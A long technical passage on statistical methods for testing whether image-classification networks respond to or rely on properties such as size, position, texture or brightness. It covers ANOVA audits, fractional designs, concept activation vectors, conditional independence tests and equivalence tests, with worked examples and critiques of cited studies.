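Kharyuk and colleagues altered photographs in several ways at once and computed what share of the variance in a network's internal activations came from each alteration. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) reports that earlier work applied Sobol indices to regions of an image. Those indices show where in the image a network responds, but not to which property. The formulas above also require the settings to vary independently, which a program can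 guarantee but a collection of photographs usually can't.

For a single scene, one can use a gradient instead. Beresna and Fiume (2026), in *Scene Parameter Saliency via Differentiable Light Transport*, use a differentiable renderer, so one backward pass gives the derivative of any number computed from the image with respect to every scene setting. If that number were a network's output, the pass would give the path sensitivity from the second section for all the settings at once. Beresna and Fiume found that the ranking of the settings differed substantially between measures such as glare and average brightness, even for the same scene.

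### Auditing a network with planted flaws

In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) used one-way ANOVA to look for faults he had deliberately created. His first experiment used dSprites, a collection of drawn squares, ellipses and hearts in 6 sizes, 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions. He trained a small network to name the shape, using a set of 30,000 images that had two flaws. Squares were always on one side, ellipses in the middle and hearts on the other side, and only 5 of the 40 orientations occurred.

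The network got every training image right but only 49.9% of a balanced test set. Sarkar then ran it on 5,000 other balanced images and recorded the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability. He computed F for each setting and tried to correct the flaws by further training on 3,000 new images. Of these, 2,000 had varied orientations. The rest formed 500 pairs that differed only in horizontal position, and a penalty discouraged the network from responding differently to the two images of a pair:

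training loss = task loss + 0.5 × average squared difference in internal activations

The shares in this table follow from his F values if he treated every value of a setting as its own group:

| Setting | Values | F before | F after | Share of variance before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shape | 3 | 219.7 | 8.3 | 8.1% | 0.3% |
| size | 6 | 5.8 | 26.3 | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| orientation | 40 | 45.9 | 20.3 | 26.5% | 13.8% |
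| horizontal position | 32 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| vertical position | 32 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Shape has by far the highest F before correction, but orientation accounts for three times as much of the variance as shape does. This happens because F divides the between-group sum of squares by the number of groups minus one, which is 39 for orientation and 2 for shape.

The audit clearly detected the missing orientations, but the evidence for the position shortcut is much weaker. All five settings were statistically significant, so significance alone couldn't have singled out the planted flaws. Horizontal position had an F of 2.1, which is lower than that of size and barely higher than that of vertical position, and Sarkar had planted no flaw in either of those two settings.

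### Why the position shortcut nearly disappeared

The low F is what one should expect from this kind of test. Suppose there are three shapes and three positions, and a network answers "square" for anything on the left, "ellipse" for anything in the middle and "heart" for anything on the right. Let the loss be 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one:

| | Left | Middle | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
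| square | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| ellipse | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| heart | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

This network uses only position, but its average loss is the same at every position. One-way ANOVAs show no effect of position or shape. All of the variation comes from the interaction between the two, so the first-order Sobol index of position is 0 and its total index is 1.

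Sarkar's network wasn't quite this extreme, because position alone would have given it an accuracy of about a third rather than a half. It may also have made slightly more errors in some positions than in others, which would explain why F was 2.1 and not about 1. But most of the shortcut's effect should be in the interaction between shape and position, which he didn't test. He acknowledges that one-way tests examine only average effects and that some cases may need an ANOVA with several settings.

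A two-way ANOVA would solve the problem, and so would recording a different output, such as the probability of "square". In the table above, that probability is 1 on the left and 0 elsewhere, whatever the shape, so position accounts for all of its variance even in a one-way test. The loss obscures this because it also depends on the correct answer, and so measures where a network fails rather than what it responds to.

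The same problem affects the result after correction. Sarkar takes the fall in F from 2.1 to 1.0 as a sign that the shortcut is gone, but a network that used only position could also have an F of about 1. The rise in test accuracy to 75.1% is better evidence, though some of that rise must come from the added orientations. Training on the same images without the penalty gave 79.0%, and training on the same number of images drawn at random from the balanced collection gave 82.4%.

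### After the correction, other settings stood out

The second experiment used drawn scenes with three objects. The network had to assign every pixel to one of four classes. In the 500 training scenes only the objects' material varied, while the lighting, background, camera angle and occlusion (how much one object hides another) stayed the same. Sarkar measured accuracy by the overlap between the predicted and correct regions, which is 1 for a perfect result. With 100 extra scenes and 200 pairs for the penalty, the overlap rose from 0.948 to 0.998. These are the F values on 400 balanced scenes:

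| Setting | F before | F after |
|---|---|---|
| light direction | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| light intensity | 10.3 | 97.6 |
| background complexity | 89.8 | 9.8 |
| object material | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| camera angle | 2.2 | 134.5 |
| occlusion | 5.9 | 2.6 |

The audit found the background easily because an unfamiliar background can raise the loss whatever else is in the scene. Sarkar calls this a shortcut, but unfamiliarity seems a simpler explanation, because the background never varied in training, so the network couldn't have learned to associate particular backgrounds with particular answers.

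The F values for background and light direction fell after the correction, but those for camera angle and light intensity rose greatly. Sarkar calls this sensitivity transfer. He suggests that the penalty suppresses the network's response to some settings, which frees capacity that the network then uses to respond to others. This is a hypothesis, since he didn't measure how the network used its capacity.

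The network may not have become more sensitive to camera angle. F divides the variation in loss between camera angles by the variation within each angle, and the variation within each angle probably fell sharply once the network was nearly perfect. Suppose two camera angles have 200 scenes each. Before correction, the average losses differ by 0.03, and the losses at each angle have a standard deviation of 0.2, so F is about 2. If the difference falls to 0.01 and the standard deviation to 0.01, F rises to 100, although the effect of camera angle is a third of what it was. The average loss at each angle, before and after correction, would show whether this happened.

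The choice of training scenes may also have contributed. Camera angle and light intensity were constant in the original training scenes, and Sarkar's method for filling a gap draws the other settings from the original training distribution. The corrected network may therefore have trained on few scenes with new camera angles, which could explain why most of its remaining errors occurred there. Auditing the network that trained on the same scenes without the penalty could isolate the penalty's effect, but the published F values cover only the network trained with it.

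Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen others. They tested this on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a set of images with several deliberately misleading cues. This independent evidence makes Sarkar's interpretation more plausible, but it doesn't show that freed capacity is the cause.

### A program in which style changes size

In the third experiment, Sarkar compared two programs that draw coloured shapes. In one, all the settings were independent. In the other, the "rough" style also made objects 30% larger and the "sketchy" style made them 21% smaller. A medium object in the rough style measured 15.6 pixels from centre to edge, almost as much as a large object in the clean style (16 pixels).

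| Setting | F, independent settings | F, style also changes size |
|---|---|---|
| shape | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| colour | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| size | 11.4 | 3.6 |
| style | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| position | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The changes for style and size are consistent with a network that responds to the size of the drawn object. In the second program, that size depends partly on the style setting, so F rises for style and falls for the size setting. Leakage in an image-editing model is the same problem. A balanced design doesn't prevent it, because it balances the settings, not the properties of the finished image.

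Sarkar concludes that the audit can detect this kind of entanglement. But the audit relied on comparison with a program known to be free of it, which wouldn't normally be available. Someone who saw only the right-hand column would probably conclude that the network is sensitive to style. The F for shape also fell by 4.1, almost as much as the F for style rose, although both programs draw shape in the same way. A change of this size therefore doesn't show which settings are entangled. Measuring the objects in the finished images would be simpler and more reliable.

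### Eight images for five settings

The number of combinations doubles with every added two-valued setting, so experimenters often run only a chosen fraction of them, which can give misleading estimates. In the NIST example, the handbook uses four of the eight runs (the first, fourth, sixth and seventh in the table of scores above) and estimates a main effect of 8 for the first factor, close to the 8.5 from all eight. But for the second factor, position in our version, the same four runs give 16 instead of 1.5, and the other four give −13. These estimates are wrong because in either half, one can't separate the effect of position from the interaction between size and lamp.

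A design's resolution describes how serious such mixing is. At resolution III, main effects are mixed with interactions between two settings, while at resolution IV they are mixed only with interactions between three or more.

Sarkar states that eight runs are enough for five two-valued settings at resolution IV. With the settings labelled A to E, he varies A, B and C freely and codes low values as −1 and high values as +1. He then sets D = A × B and E = A × C. Multiplying each equation by its left-hand side gives products that are always +1:

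A × B × D = 1, A × C × E = 1 and, multiplying these two, B × C × D × E = 1

The resolution is the number of settings in the shortest such product, which is three. NIST lists five settings in eight runs as resolution III, and the textbook *Tables of 2^(k-p) Fractional Factorial Designs* gives the same resolution for this exact design, in which every main effect is confounded with at least one two-way interaction. Eight runs allow resolution IV for only four settings. In the NIST table, five settings need 16 runs to exceed resolution III, which gives resolution V.

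The mistake matters for the kind of flaw that Sarkar planted. If the letters follow the order in which he lists the settings, A is shape, B is size and D is horizontal position. Since D = A × B, B also equals A × D. Suppose a network is shown two shapes and infers the shape from the position, so that its loss is 0 when A and D match and 1 when they don't. In this design, its loss would be 0 for all four large objects and 1 for all four small ones. An experimenter would conclude that the network fails on small objects, although its output doesn't depend on size.

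The published F values don't have this problem, because Sarkar computed them from the 5,000 and 400 balanced images. But he recommends the eight-run design when no balanced set is available.

### From drawn scenes to photographs

In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) produced more realistic scenes using a collection of 2,618 detailed three-dimensional models of objects from 560 ImageNet categories. Their program has nine settings: four for the camera, three for the light, and the hue and saturation of the background. They tested 20 networks on 100 of the categories, with 5,000 images per object spread over the whole range of the settings. The output was the score of the correct category minus the highest score among the other categories, so a negative value means a wrong answer.

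For each network and object, they fitted a regression that predicts this output from the settings, then a second one that adds squared terms and interactions between pairs of settings. Camera distance had the largest average effect, with errors more likely as the camera moved away, and lighting mattered less. The squared terms showed that very high and very low camera positions were especially harmful, a pattern that a straight line would partly miss. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet were about equally accurate on both ImageNet and the drawn scenes, but differed markedly in their sensitivity to background saturation and light strength.

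The ranking of the settings depends on their ranges. Galella and colleagues measured each setting in standard deviations, so a narrower range of distances would probably have made distance look less important. They varied the distance from 1 to 8 in the program's units. Even at a distance of 1, five of the objects took up so few pixels that none of three reference networks recognised them. One of these networks recognised all five when the camera could come closer. Distance also changes how much of the frame the object fills, so the result may reflect the object's size in the image as much as its distance.

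The researchers attribute the effects of camera distance and height to a bias in ImageNet, whose photographs presumably include few objects seen from far away or from unusual angles, but they didn't count such photographs. They say their scenes are meant for comparing networks, not for measuring how robust a network would be in actual use. The program can't yet vary texture, hide part of an object or add other objects around it, all of which are common in photographs. Sarkar's drawings are simpler still, and he notes that his method needs more testing on images from diffusion models, whose settings are harder to separate.

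A sensitivity measured on drawn scenes therefore needs a separate test before anyone applies it to photographs. For camera distance, one could photograph the same real objects from several distances and check whether the networks that were most sensitive in the drawn scenes also lose the most accuracy on the photographs. Similar average accuracy on drawings and photographs wouldn't show that the sensitivities match, since ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet have similar accuracies but different sensitivities.

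## Measuring from unedited images

Photographs of the same kind of object already differ in size, brightness and shape, and a researcher can use these differences instead of editing pictures or drawing scenes. This avoids editing errors, but the researcher can't choose which properties vary separately.

Some of these methods use example images to find a direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to a property, then differentiate the output along that direction. Others need only the network's outputs, and test whether they vary with the property among images that share a true label.

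### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that needs neither a formula for the property nor a program that can draw it. To find out whether a network responds to stripes when it recognises zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. Some of the paper's experiments used only 30 images. The researcher runs both sets through the network and records the activations at a chosen hidden layer, which gives one list of numbers per picture. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations. The concept activation vector, v, has length 1, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped pictures.

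The next step is to compute, for each photograph x of a zebra, how fast the zebra score z changes as the activations a move along v:

S(x) = v · ∂z/∂a

Suppose the layer has two units and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the score rises by 0.5 per unit of the first activation and falls by 0.25 per unit of the second, S is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. If 85 of 100 photographs have a positive S, the score is 0.85.

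Because the TCAV score counts only signs, it doesn't measure the size of the response. A network with S = 0.0001 for every zebra scores 1, while one with S = 5 for half of the zebras and −5 for the other half scores 0.5. Random directions also score 0.5 on average, so the second network would seem not to respond to stripes at all. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that accounts for magnitude.

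Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so the researchers repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. With so many repetitions, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5.

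The vector also depends on everything else that distinguishes the example pictures from the random ones. Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs wore suits. To separate related properties, researchers can replace the random pictures with examples of the alternatives, such as dots and meshes for stripes. The vector then points from dots and meshes towards stripes, instead of towards patterned things in general.

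People seem to find TCAV scores easier to interpret than heatmaps. In the printed-caption experiment described in the first section, Yeh and colleagues report that participants who saw the scores could almost always tell which network used the caption. However, the caption and the object were easy to vary separately, which is not true of many properties.

### Vectors for quantities

Doctors often care about quantities, such as the area of a cell's nucleus, that are not simply present or absent. Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020), in *Concept attribution*, therefore replace the classifier with a linear regression that predicts the measured property from the activations:

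p(x) = v · a(x) + error

They scale v to length 1, call it a regression concept vector, and compute S(x) as before. To summarise the results for a class of images, they use a score that takes both signs into account:

Br = R² × (mean of S) / (standard deviation of S)

R² is the share of the variation in the property that the regression accounts for on new images. If R² is 0.6 and S has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, Br is 1.2. The final step divides all the scores by the largest absolute value, so the strongest property gets 1 or −1. A property's final score can therefore change when someone adds another property to the list.

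Br still doesn't measure the size of the effect. Making every S a thousand times smaller shrinks the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, so Br stays at 1.2. A weak but consistent response can therefore get a higher score than a strong but variable one.

In their main medical example, Graziani and colleagues studied a network that distinguishes tumour from normal tissue with 92% accuracy in microscope images from breast cancer patients. They computed the vectors from 300 other images in which people had outlined the nuclei. The four properties were the area of the nuclei and three measures of texture. Contrast is high when neighbouring pixels differ greatly, angular second moment is high when the texture is uniform, and correlation is high when a pixel's brightness is predictable from its neighbour's.

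| Property of the nuclei | TCAV score | Br |
|---|---|---|
| area | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| contrast | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| angular second moment | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| correlation | 0.01 | −1 |

According to both scores, the network's output for tumour rises with contrast and falls as the texture becomes more uniform or predictable. The researchers consider their explanations consistent with clinical guidelines, which treat irregular nuclei as a warning sign. The result for area is less clear, because only 34% of the images have a positive S, yet Br is positive, so the mean of S must be positive too. This is possible if a minority of images have large positive values of S and the majority have small negative ones. A plot of all the values would show whether this is the case.

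### Encoding a property is not using it

Like the probes in the first section, the R² in the formula for Br measures only encoding. In the deepest layer that Graziani and colleagues tested, R² for nucleus area was 0.46. It rose to 0.60 when they kept only each filter's largest activation across the image. They also studied a network that grades retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. For six measures of the width and curvature of blood vessels, R² was between 0.56 and 0.76 in the last layer.

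In *Testing the Ability of Convolutional Neural Networks to Learn Radiomic Features*, Klyuzhin, Xu and colleagues (2020) asked whether networks can learn such measurements. They trained small networks, each to predict one of 16 standard measures of tumours from PET scans, which show how much of a radioactive tracer each part of the body has absorbed. They used two collections of real tumour images and two of artificial ones, with 4,000 training images in each.

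The networks learned size and intensity well but had difficulty with irregular shapes. These are the rank correlations between predicted and true values for a network with five convolutional layers on the artificial two-dimensional images:

| Measure | Correlation |
|---|---|
| mean intensity | 1.00 |
| area | 1.00 |
| maximum diameter | 0.98 |
| texture contrast | 0.87 |
| sphericity | 0.68 |
| solidity | 0.67 |

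Solidity is a tumour's area divided by the area of the smallest convex outline around it. Separate networks predicted both areas almost perfectly, so the researchers suspect that networks have trouble with ratios. Blur could also have hidden details of the outline, but giving the networks a sharp black-and-white mask of the tumour reduced the errors for sphericity and solidity by only about 20%. The networks also needed more data to learn shape than area. The gap between training and test error was as small for area with about 100 training images as for sphericity with 3,900, and even then the test error for sphericity was twice as large.

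Klyuzhin and colleagues suggest that networks trained on clinical tasks may underuse shape, especially since many medical studies have only about 100 images. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. A network that can easily learn to measure area may ignore area when it predicts survival. A network that can't measure sphericity accurately may still be sensitive to it, for example because its output depends on how much edge there is in the image. Making a tumour's outline more jagged will then change the output, even though the network never computes sphericity.

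Dai, Shen and Pan (2022), in *Significance Tests of Feature Relevance for a Black-Box Learner*, train one network on intact images and another on images with a chosen region set to a constant value, then compare the networks' errors on new images. As with the network trained on altered lung scans, the result shows whether the region adds information about the true outcome, not whether an existing network uses it.

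### Correlated properties have similar vectors

When two properties occur together in the example images, their vectors tend to point in similar directions. Graziani and colleagues give an extreme case with handwritten digits, where the numbers of black and white pixels add up to a constant, so their vectors point in exactly opposite directions. In a network that distinguishes zeros from ones, the vectors for perimeter and eccentricity (how elongated a digit is) were also almost opposite, at an angle of 174 degrees. This comes from the dataset, in which ones are elongated and have a short outline, while zeros are rounder and have a long one. Moving along the eccentricity vector is therefore nearly the same as moving towards a shorter perimeter, and S can't show which of the two properties matters to the network.

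This can produce a false finding. Suppose, for example, that a hidden layer has two units. One is +1 for large discs and −1 for small ones, and the other is +1 for bright discs and −1 for dim ones. In the example images, 90% of the large discs are bright and 90% of the small discs are dim. A simple way to get a vector for size is to subtract the average activations for small discs from those for large discs, which gives the direction (1, 0.8). The same calculation for brightness gives (0.8, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.98.

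Suppose a network's score is 3 times the brightness unit. The score doesn't depend on size, but S along the size vector is 3 × 0.8/√(1 + 0.8²), or about 1.9, for every image. The TCAV score for size is therefore 1, as it was for colour in the experiment with coloured bars. A linear classifier would give a better vector here, because the first unit alone separates large discs from small ones. But if that unit were noisy, the classifier would also use brightness to predict size, and its vector would again be a mixture of the two units.

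Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found this problem in celebrity photographs, where attributes that often occur together, such as smiling and high cheekbones, had very similar vectors. Using the vector for "necktie" to edit a face could also add a moustache. Their remedy is to compute all the vectors together and penalise any pair that isn't perpendicular:

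loss = misfit to the labels + α × departure from perpendicular

If α is too large, the vectors become perpendicular but no longer correspond to the properties. The researchers therefore also check how well each vector separates images with the property from those without it. They tested the method on the celebrity photographs and on drawings of birds in which 70% of the birds with a given beak had the same tail. On both, the vectors became perpendicular or nearly so, and separated the images almost as well as before.

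In the disc example, this method could recover the right answer, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the perpendicular vectors closest to the original pair. This works only because the network happens to store size and brightness in perpendicular directions. If a larger disc instead moved the activations along (1, 0) and a brighter one moved them along (0.6, 0.8), at least one vector in any perpendicular pair would be wrong. The separation check may miss this error, because when most large discs are bright, a vector that points partly in the brightness direction also separates large discs from small ones.

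### Testing the output given the true label

Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, need no access to the inside of the network. They measure the property in many images, run the network on each and test whether its output still varies with the property once they take the true label into account. Their null hypothesis is conditional independence:

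P(output | property, true label) = P(output | true label)

The true label matters because it can tie the property to the output even if the network ignores the property. Suppose a network sorts 200 discs into classes A and B:

| True class | Size | Discs | Answered A | Share answered A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | large | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| A | small | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| B | large | 20 | 2 | 10% |
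| B | small | 80 | 8 | 10% |

Across both classes, the network answers A for 74% of the large discs and 26% of the small ones. But size makes no difference within each class, so these counts give no reason to reject the null hypothesis. If the network had answered A for 78 of the large discs in class A and 12 of the small ones, the shares would be 98% and 60%, and the test would reject the null hypothesis.

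Reimers and colleagues justify the method with a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach: if two quantities are dependent, either one causes the other or they share a cause. In their causal model, the true label is the only possible shared cause. The output can't cause the property, because the network computes the output afterwards. So if the property and the output are still dependent among images with the same true label, the property must affect the output.

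They first tried the method on a case with a known answer. A tiny network had to distinguish a box from a cross, and could detect only one pattern of 3 by 2 pixels. Seven such patterns occur in every box and in no cross, so the strength of each one accounted for more than 97.5% of the variance in the network's output. After conditioning on the true label, only the pattern the network had learned was still related to the output. For the other six, the p-values ranged from 0.38 to 0.98.

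This worked because the researchers had added independent random noise to every pixel, which made the seven patterns vary somewhat separately from box to box. Patterns in real photographs may not vary separately.

### Objects, birds and skin lesions

In a larger experiment, Reimers and colleagues tested a network that lists the objects in everyday photographs from MS COCO, a collection with 80 kinds of object. For each kind, they tested whether the network's score depended on the share of the image the object covered and on its position. They used a test that also detects non-linear relationships, with a significance level of 0.001.

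| Property of the object | Kinds of object with a significant result |
|---|---|
| area | 73 |
| vertical position | 51 |
| top or bottom half | 25 |
| horizontal position | 10 |
| left or right half | 1 |

The last two rows make sense because the network's training included mirror images. A network that treats left and right alike can still respond to an object's distance from the centre. Its response would then depend on the object's horizontal position but not on which half of the image the object is in.

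Area was not significant for toasters and hairdryers, among others. The researchers suggest that the network may recognise these two from their surroundings. But each appears in fewer than 75 photographs, compared with an average of 1,267, so the test may have had too little data to detect an effect, and the nonsignificant result does not show that the network is insensitive to area.

The same caution applies to their test of a network that distinguishes two species of sparrow. The white-throated sparrow has a yellow patch near the eye and a white throat, and the white-crowned sparrow lacks these markings. Neither the area nor the colour of the markings had a significant relationship with the output, and the researchers conclude that the network doesn't use them. But they had only 120 photographs. A more basic problem is that conditioning on the species removes the difference between having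 the yellow patch and not having it. A network that checked only whether the patch was there would give the same answer for every white-throated sparrow, whatever the size of its patch, so the test would show no relationship even though the network used the patch.

Like a one-way analysis of variance, the test can also miss properties that matter only in combination. Yeh and colleagues describe a model with several on-off inputs, each on half the time, independently of the others. The model outputs 1 if an odd number of inputs are on, so changing any one input always changes the output, but the output is statistically independent of each input on its own.

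The method is most useful for properties that are hard to edit without changing others, such as the symmetry of a skin lesion. Reimers and colleagues measured symmetry by counting the lines along which one could fold the lesion's outline onto itself. They found that symmetry was related to one network's score for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth (p = 0.022), but found no such relation with its score for melanoma (p = 0.63).

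### When size and brightness vary together

Properties can still be entangled in unedited images. The argument from Reichenbach's principle fails if something other than the true label affects both the property and the output. In everyday photographs, for example, an object that covers more of the image was often closer to the camera, so it may also be sharper and more detailed. The 73 significant results for area could therefore partly reflect a response to detail.

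Suppose a network answers A for every bright disc and B for every dim one, whatever the size. These are its answers for 100 discs that all belong to class A:

| Disc | Number | Answered A |
|---|---|---|
| large, bright | 40 | 40 |
| small, bright | 10 | 10 |
| large, dim | 10 | 0 |
| small, dim | 40 | 0 |

The network answers A for 80% of the large discs and 20% of the small ones. If size and answer were independent, a difference this large would occur less than once in a million samples. The test therefore identifies size as relevant, although the network does not use it.

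Conditioning on brightness as well as the true label solves the problem here. Among the bright discs, the network answers A for every disc, large or small, and among the dim discs it never answers A. But this comparison depends on the 20 discs that are small and bright or large and dim. If there were only 50 large, bright discs and 50 small, dim ones, each level of brightness would have discs of only one size, so we couldn't compare sizes. A network that responded only to size would then give the same answers as this one.

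Strong correlations cause nearly as much trouble as perfect ones. One texture measure of skin cancer metastases, discussed in the third section, had a correlation of 0.98 with volume. Holding volume fixed in a linear regression would leave only 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, of that measure's variance. Estimating its effect as precisely as that of an uncorrelated measure would require about 25 times as many images.

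Brightness is also continuous, so few images share exactly the same value. *Doubly Robust Conditional Independence Testing with Generative Neural Networks* (2024) explains that conditional independence is harder to test than ordinary independence because it requires comparing distributions at every value of the conditioning variable. With a limited number of images, this requires assumptions about how the distributions behave. Dividing the images into a few groups by brightness is simpler but may not fully control for it. If the "bright" group runs from grey level 150 to 250, and its large discs average 220 while its small ones average 180, a network that responds only to brightness will still seem to respond to size within that group.

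Conditioning on more properties reduces the risk that one of them explains the result, but it also leaves less variation to study. For example, the total brightness and grey level of a uniform disc together determine its area, so researchers who condition on both cannot tell whether the network responds to size, however many images they use.

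## From a measurement to a claim of reliance

Whether researchers edit images, draw them or only collect them, the number they measure isn't enough to establish whether the network relies on the property. The output can change even if the network doesn't rely on the property, and it can stay the same even if the network does.

A hypothetical network grades photographs of single apples on a conveyor belt. It returns the probability that an apple is first grade, and a sorting machine accepts the apple if that probability is at least 0.5. Someone enlarges the apple's area by 20% in each of 100 photographs, and the probability rises by 0.08 on average.

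### When the output changes

The rise may come from leakage, because enlarging a red apple also adds red pixels, hides part of the belt and enlarges any bruises. As in the brightness example, one can test the effect of redness by adding the same amount of red to an apple of the original size. If this raises the probability by only 0.01, redness probably explains little of the rise. The bruises need a separate check, such as enlarging the apple but keeping the bruises at their original size.

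Another possibility is that the network responded to the image being unfamiliar. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) points out that removing a feature from real data usually means replacing it with an estimated value, which can add artifacts or produce inputs unlike the training data. Resizing an apple blurs its skin, and the result may be larger than any apple in the training photographs. Enlarging the apple and then shrinking it back would show how much the blur matters. Shrinking the apple by 20% would provide another test. If the network responded only to unfamiliarity, there would be no particular reason for its output to fall, so a fall of 0.07 would count against this explanation. A similar rise in unedited photographs of the same apples taken from slightly closer would also count against it.

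Finally, the change may be real but too small to affect any decision. If every apple went from 0.20 to 0.28, the machine would still reject them all. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure a cue's effect by how far the class score falls when they remove the cue, and they note that the label need not change. Most of their pictures combine a separate object and background, so they can replace one and keep the other. They also discard pairs of images in which the removal failed, changed much else or left conspicuous artifacts. These precautions deal with the first two explanations, but a fall in the score still shows only sensitivity. Showing reliance requires counting the decisions that change. If enlarging each of the 100 apples changes 14 decisions, those 14 depend on size over that range. The range must also be realistic. If the orchard's apples differ in area by only 5%, a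 response to a 20% change may never matter.

### When the output doesn't change

Let a be 1 for a large apple and 0 for a small one, and let b be 1 for a red apple and 0 for a pale one. Here are two possible networks:

| a (large) | b (red) | Output of max(a, b) | Output if 1 only when a and b differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a large red apple, the first network returns 1. Making the apple either small or pale leaves the output at 1, but making it both changes the output to 0. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, mention this problem in a common test that removes features one after another, where the feature removed first looks useless. Philosophers call this overdetermination, which *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017)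 explains as a case where a cause contributes to an effect without being necessary for it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that studies of neural networks systematically miss such causes when they test whether the output depends on each cause separately.

For large red apples, this network relies on at least one of the two cues being present, not on size in particular. For pale apples, it relies on size alone, so editing in the other direction would reveal the response to size. Enlarging a small, pale apple changes the output from 0 to 1.

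One can also average the effect of a over the two orders in which the cues could be added. This gives a quantity known as the Shapley value:

value of a = ½ [f(a only) − f(neither)] + ½ [f(both) − f(b only)] = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½

The value of b is also ½, so neither cue looks useless. However, a network that computes ½a + ½b would give the same two values, even though removing either cue would lower its output by ½. Reporting the four outputs distinguishes the two networks.

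In the network in the last column, the effects of size cancel, like those of brightening white and dark balls in the first section. If half of the apples are red, the average effect is zero, although every single change in size flips the output. Changing both cues together leaves this output as it was, so the joint edit that reveals the first network's response hides the second's:

| Measure | max(a, b), both cues present | 1 only when a and b differ, b balanced |
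|---|---|---|
| average signed change when a changes | 0 | 0 |
| average absolute change when a changes | 0 | 1 |
| absolute change when a and b both change | 1 | 0 |
| f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) | −1 | −2 |

The last row is the interaction between the cues, as in the designed scenes. It is non-zero in both cases, but computing it requires measuring the output for all four combinations of the two cues, and ten cues have 1,024 combinations. Testing only the 45 pairs takes fewer measurements. But if an image contains three cues and the network computes max(a, b, c), testing pairs would miss the network's reliance on them, because removing any two leaves the output at 1. The cues most worth testing together are probably those that occurred together in the training images, since the network could have learned to use any of them.

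Experiments on internal activations can also miss a cue's effect. Wang and Lu took cues with a known effect and replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the image without the cue, one layer at a time. In early layers, this reproduced much of the effect of removing the cue. In later layers it often had little effect, and by then the difference between the two images had spread to other locations. Someone who tested only a late layer might wrongly conclude that the cue had no influence.

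The opposite mistake is possible too. Mueller repeats a well-known example in which a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but the boulder didn't save his life. In the apple network, one hidden unit might rise with size and raise the output, while another rises with size and lowers the output by the same amount. Two experiments could correctly show that size affects the first unit and that this unit affects the output, even though changing the apple's size would not change the output.

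### Testing for indifference

Suppose brightening the belt changes the apple network's output by 0.004 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between photographs. An ordinary significance test starts from the hypothesis that the average change is zero. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a nonsignificant result can occur because there is no meaningful difference or because the sample was too small or too variable to detect one.

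Some procedures for finding shortcuts overlook this. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, examines texts that contain a surface cue but whose correct label differs from the one associated with the cue. It tests whether the classifier gives the associated label more often to these texts than to texts without the cue. It drops cues that show no significant difference before the more demanding tests on edited texts, which saves work but can discard cues that matter. If a classifier gave the associated label to 4 of 20 texts with the cue and to 10% of a large number without it, the difference wouldn't be significant at the usual 5% level, even though the first rate is twice the second.

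An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a tolerance, δ, and the test starts from the hypothesis that the average change is at least that large in one direction or the other. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives formulas for several designs. For an average change M over N photographs, with standard deviation SD, there are two statistics:

t_lower = (M + δ) / (SD/√N)

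t_upper = (M − δ) / (SD/√N)

If t_lower is high enough to rule out a change of −δ or below, and t_upper is low enough to rule out a change of +δ or above, the average change is within the tolerance. With each test at the 5% level, this happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the average change lies between −δ and +δ. For the belt, with a tolerance of 0.02:

| Photographs | 90% interval for the average change | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be within the tolerance? |
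|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.030 to 0.038 | no | no |
| 400 | −0.004 to 0.012 | no | yes |
| 2,500 | 0.001 to 0.007 | yes | yes |

Twenty-five photographs are too few to settle whether the network is sensitive to the property, while 2,500 are enough to show that the average change is real but very small. Someone who looked only at significance would miss this and call the network insensitive after 25 photographs and sensitive after 2,500. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends equivalence tests because significance tests likewise flag trivial price gaps in large datasets and miss genuine ones in small datasets.

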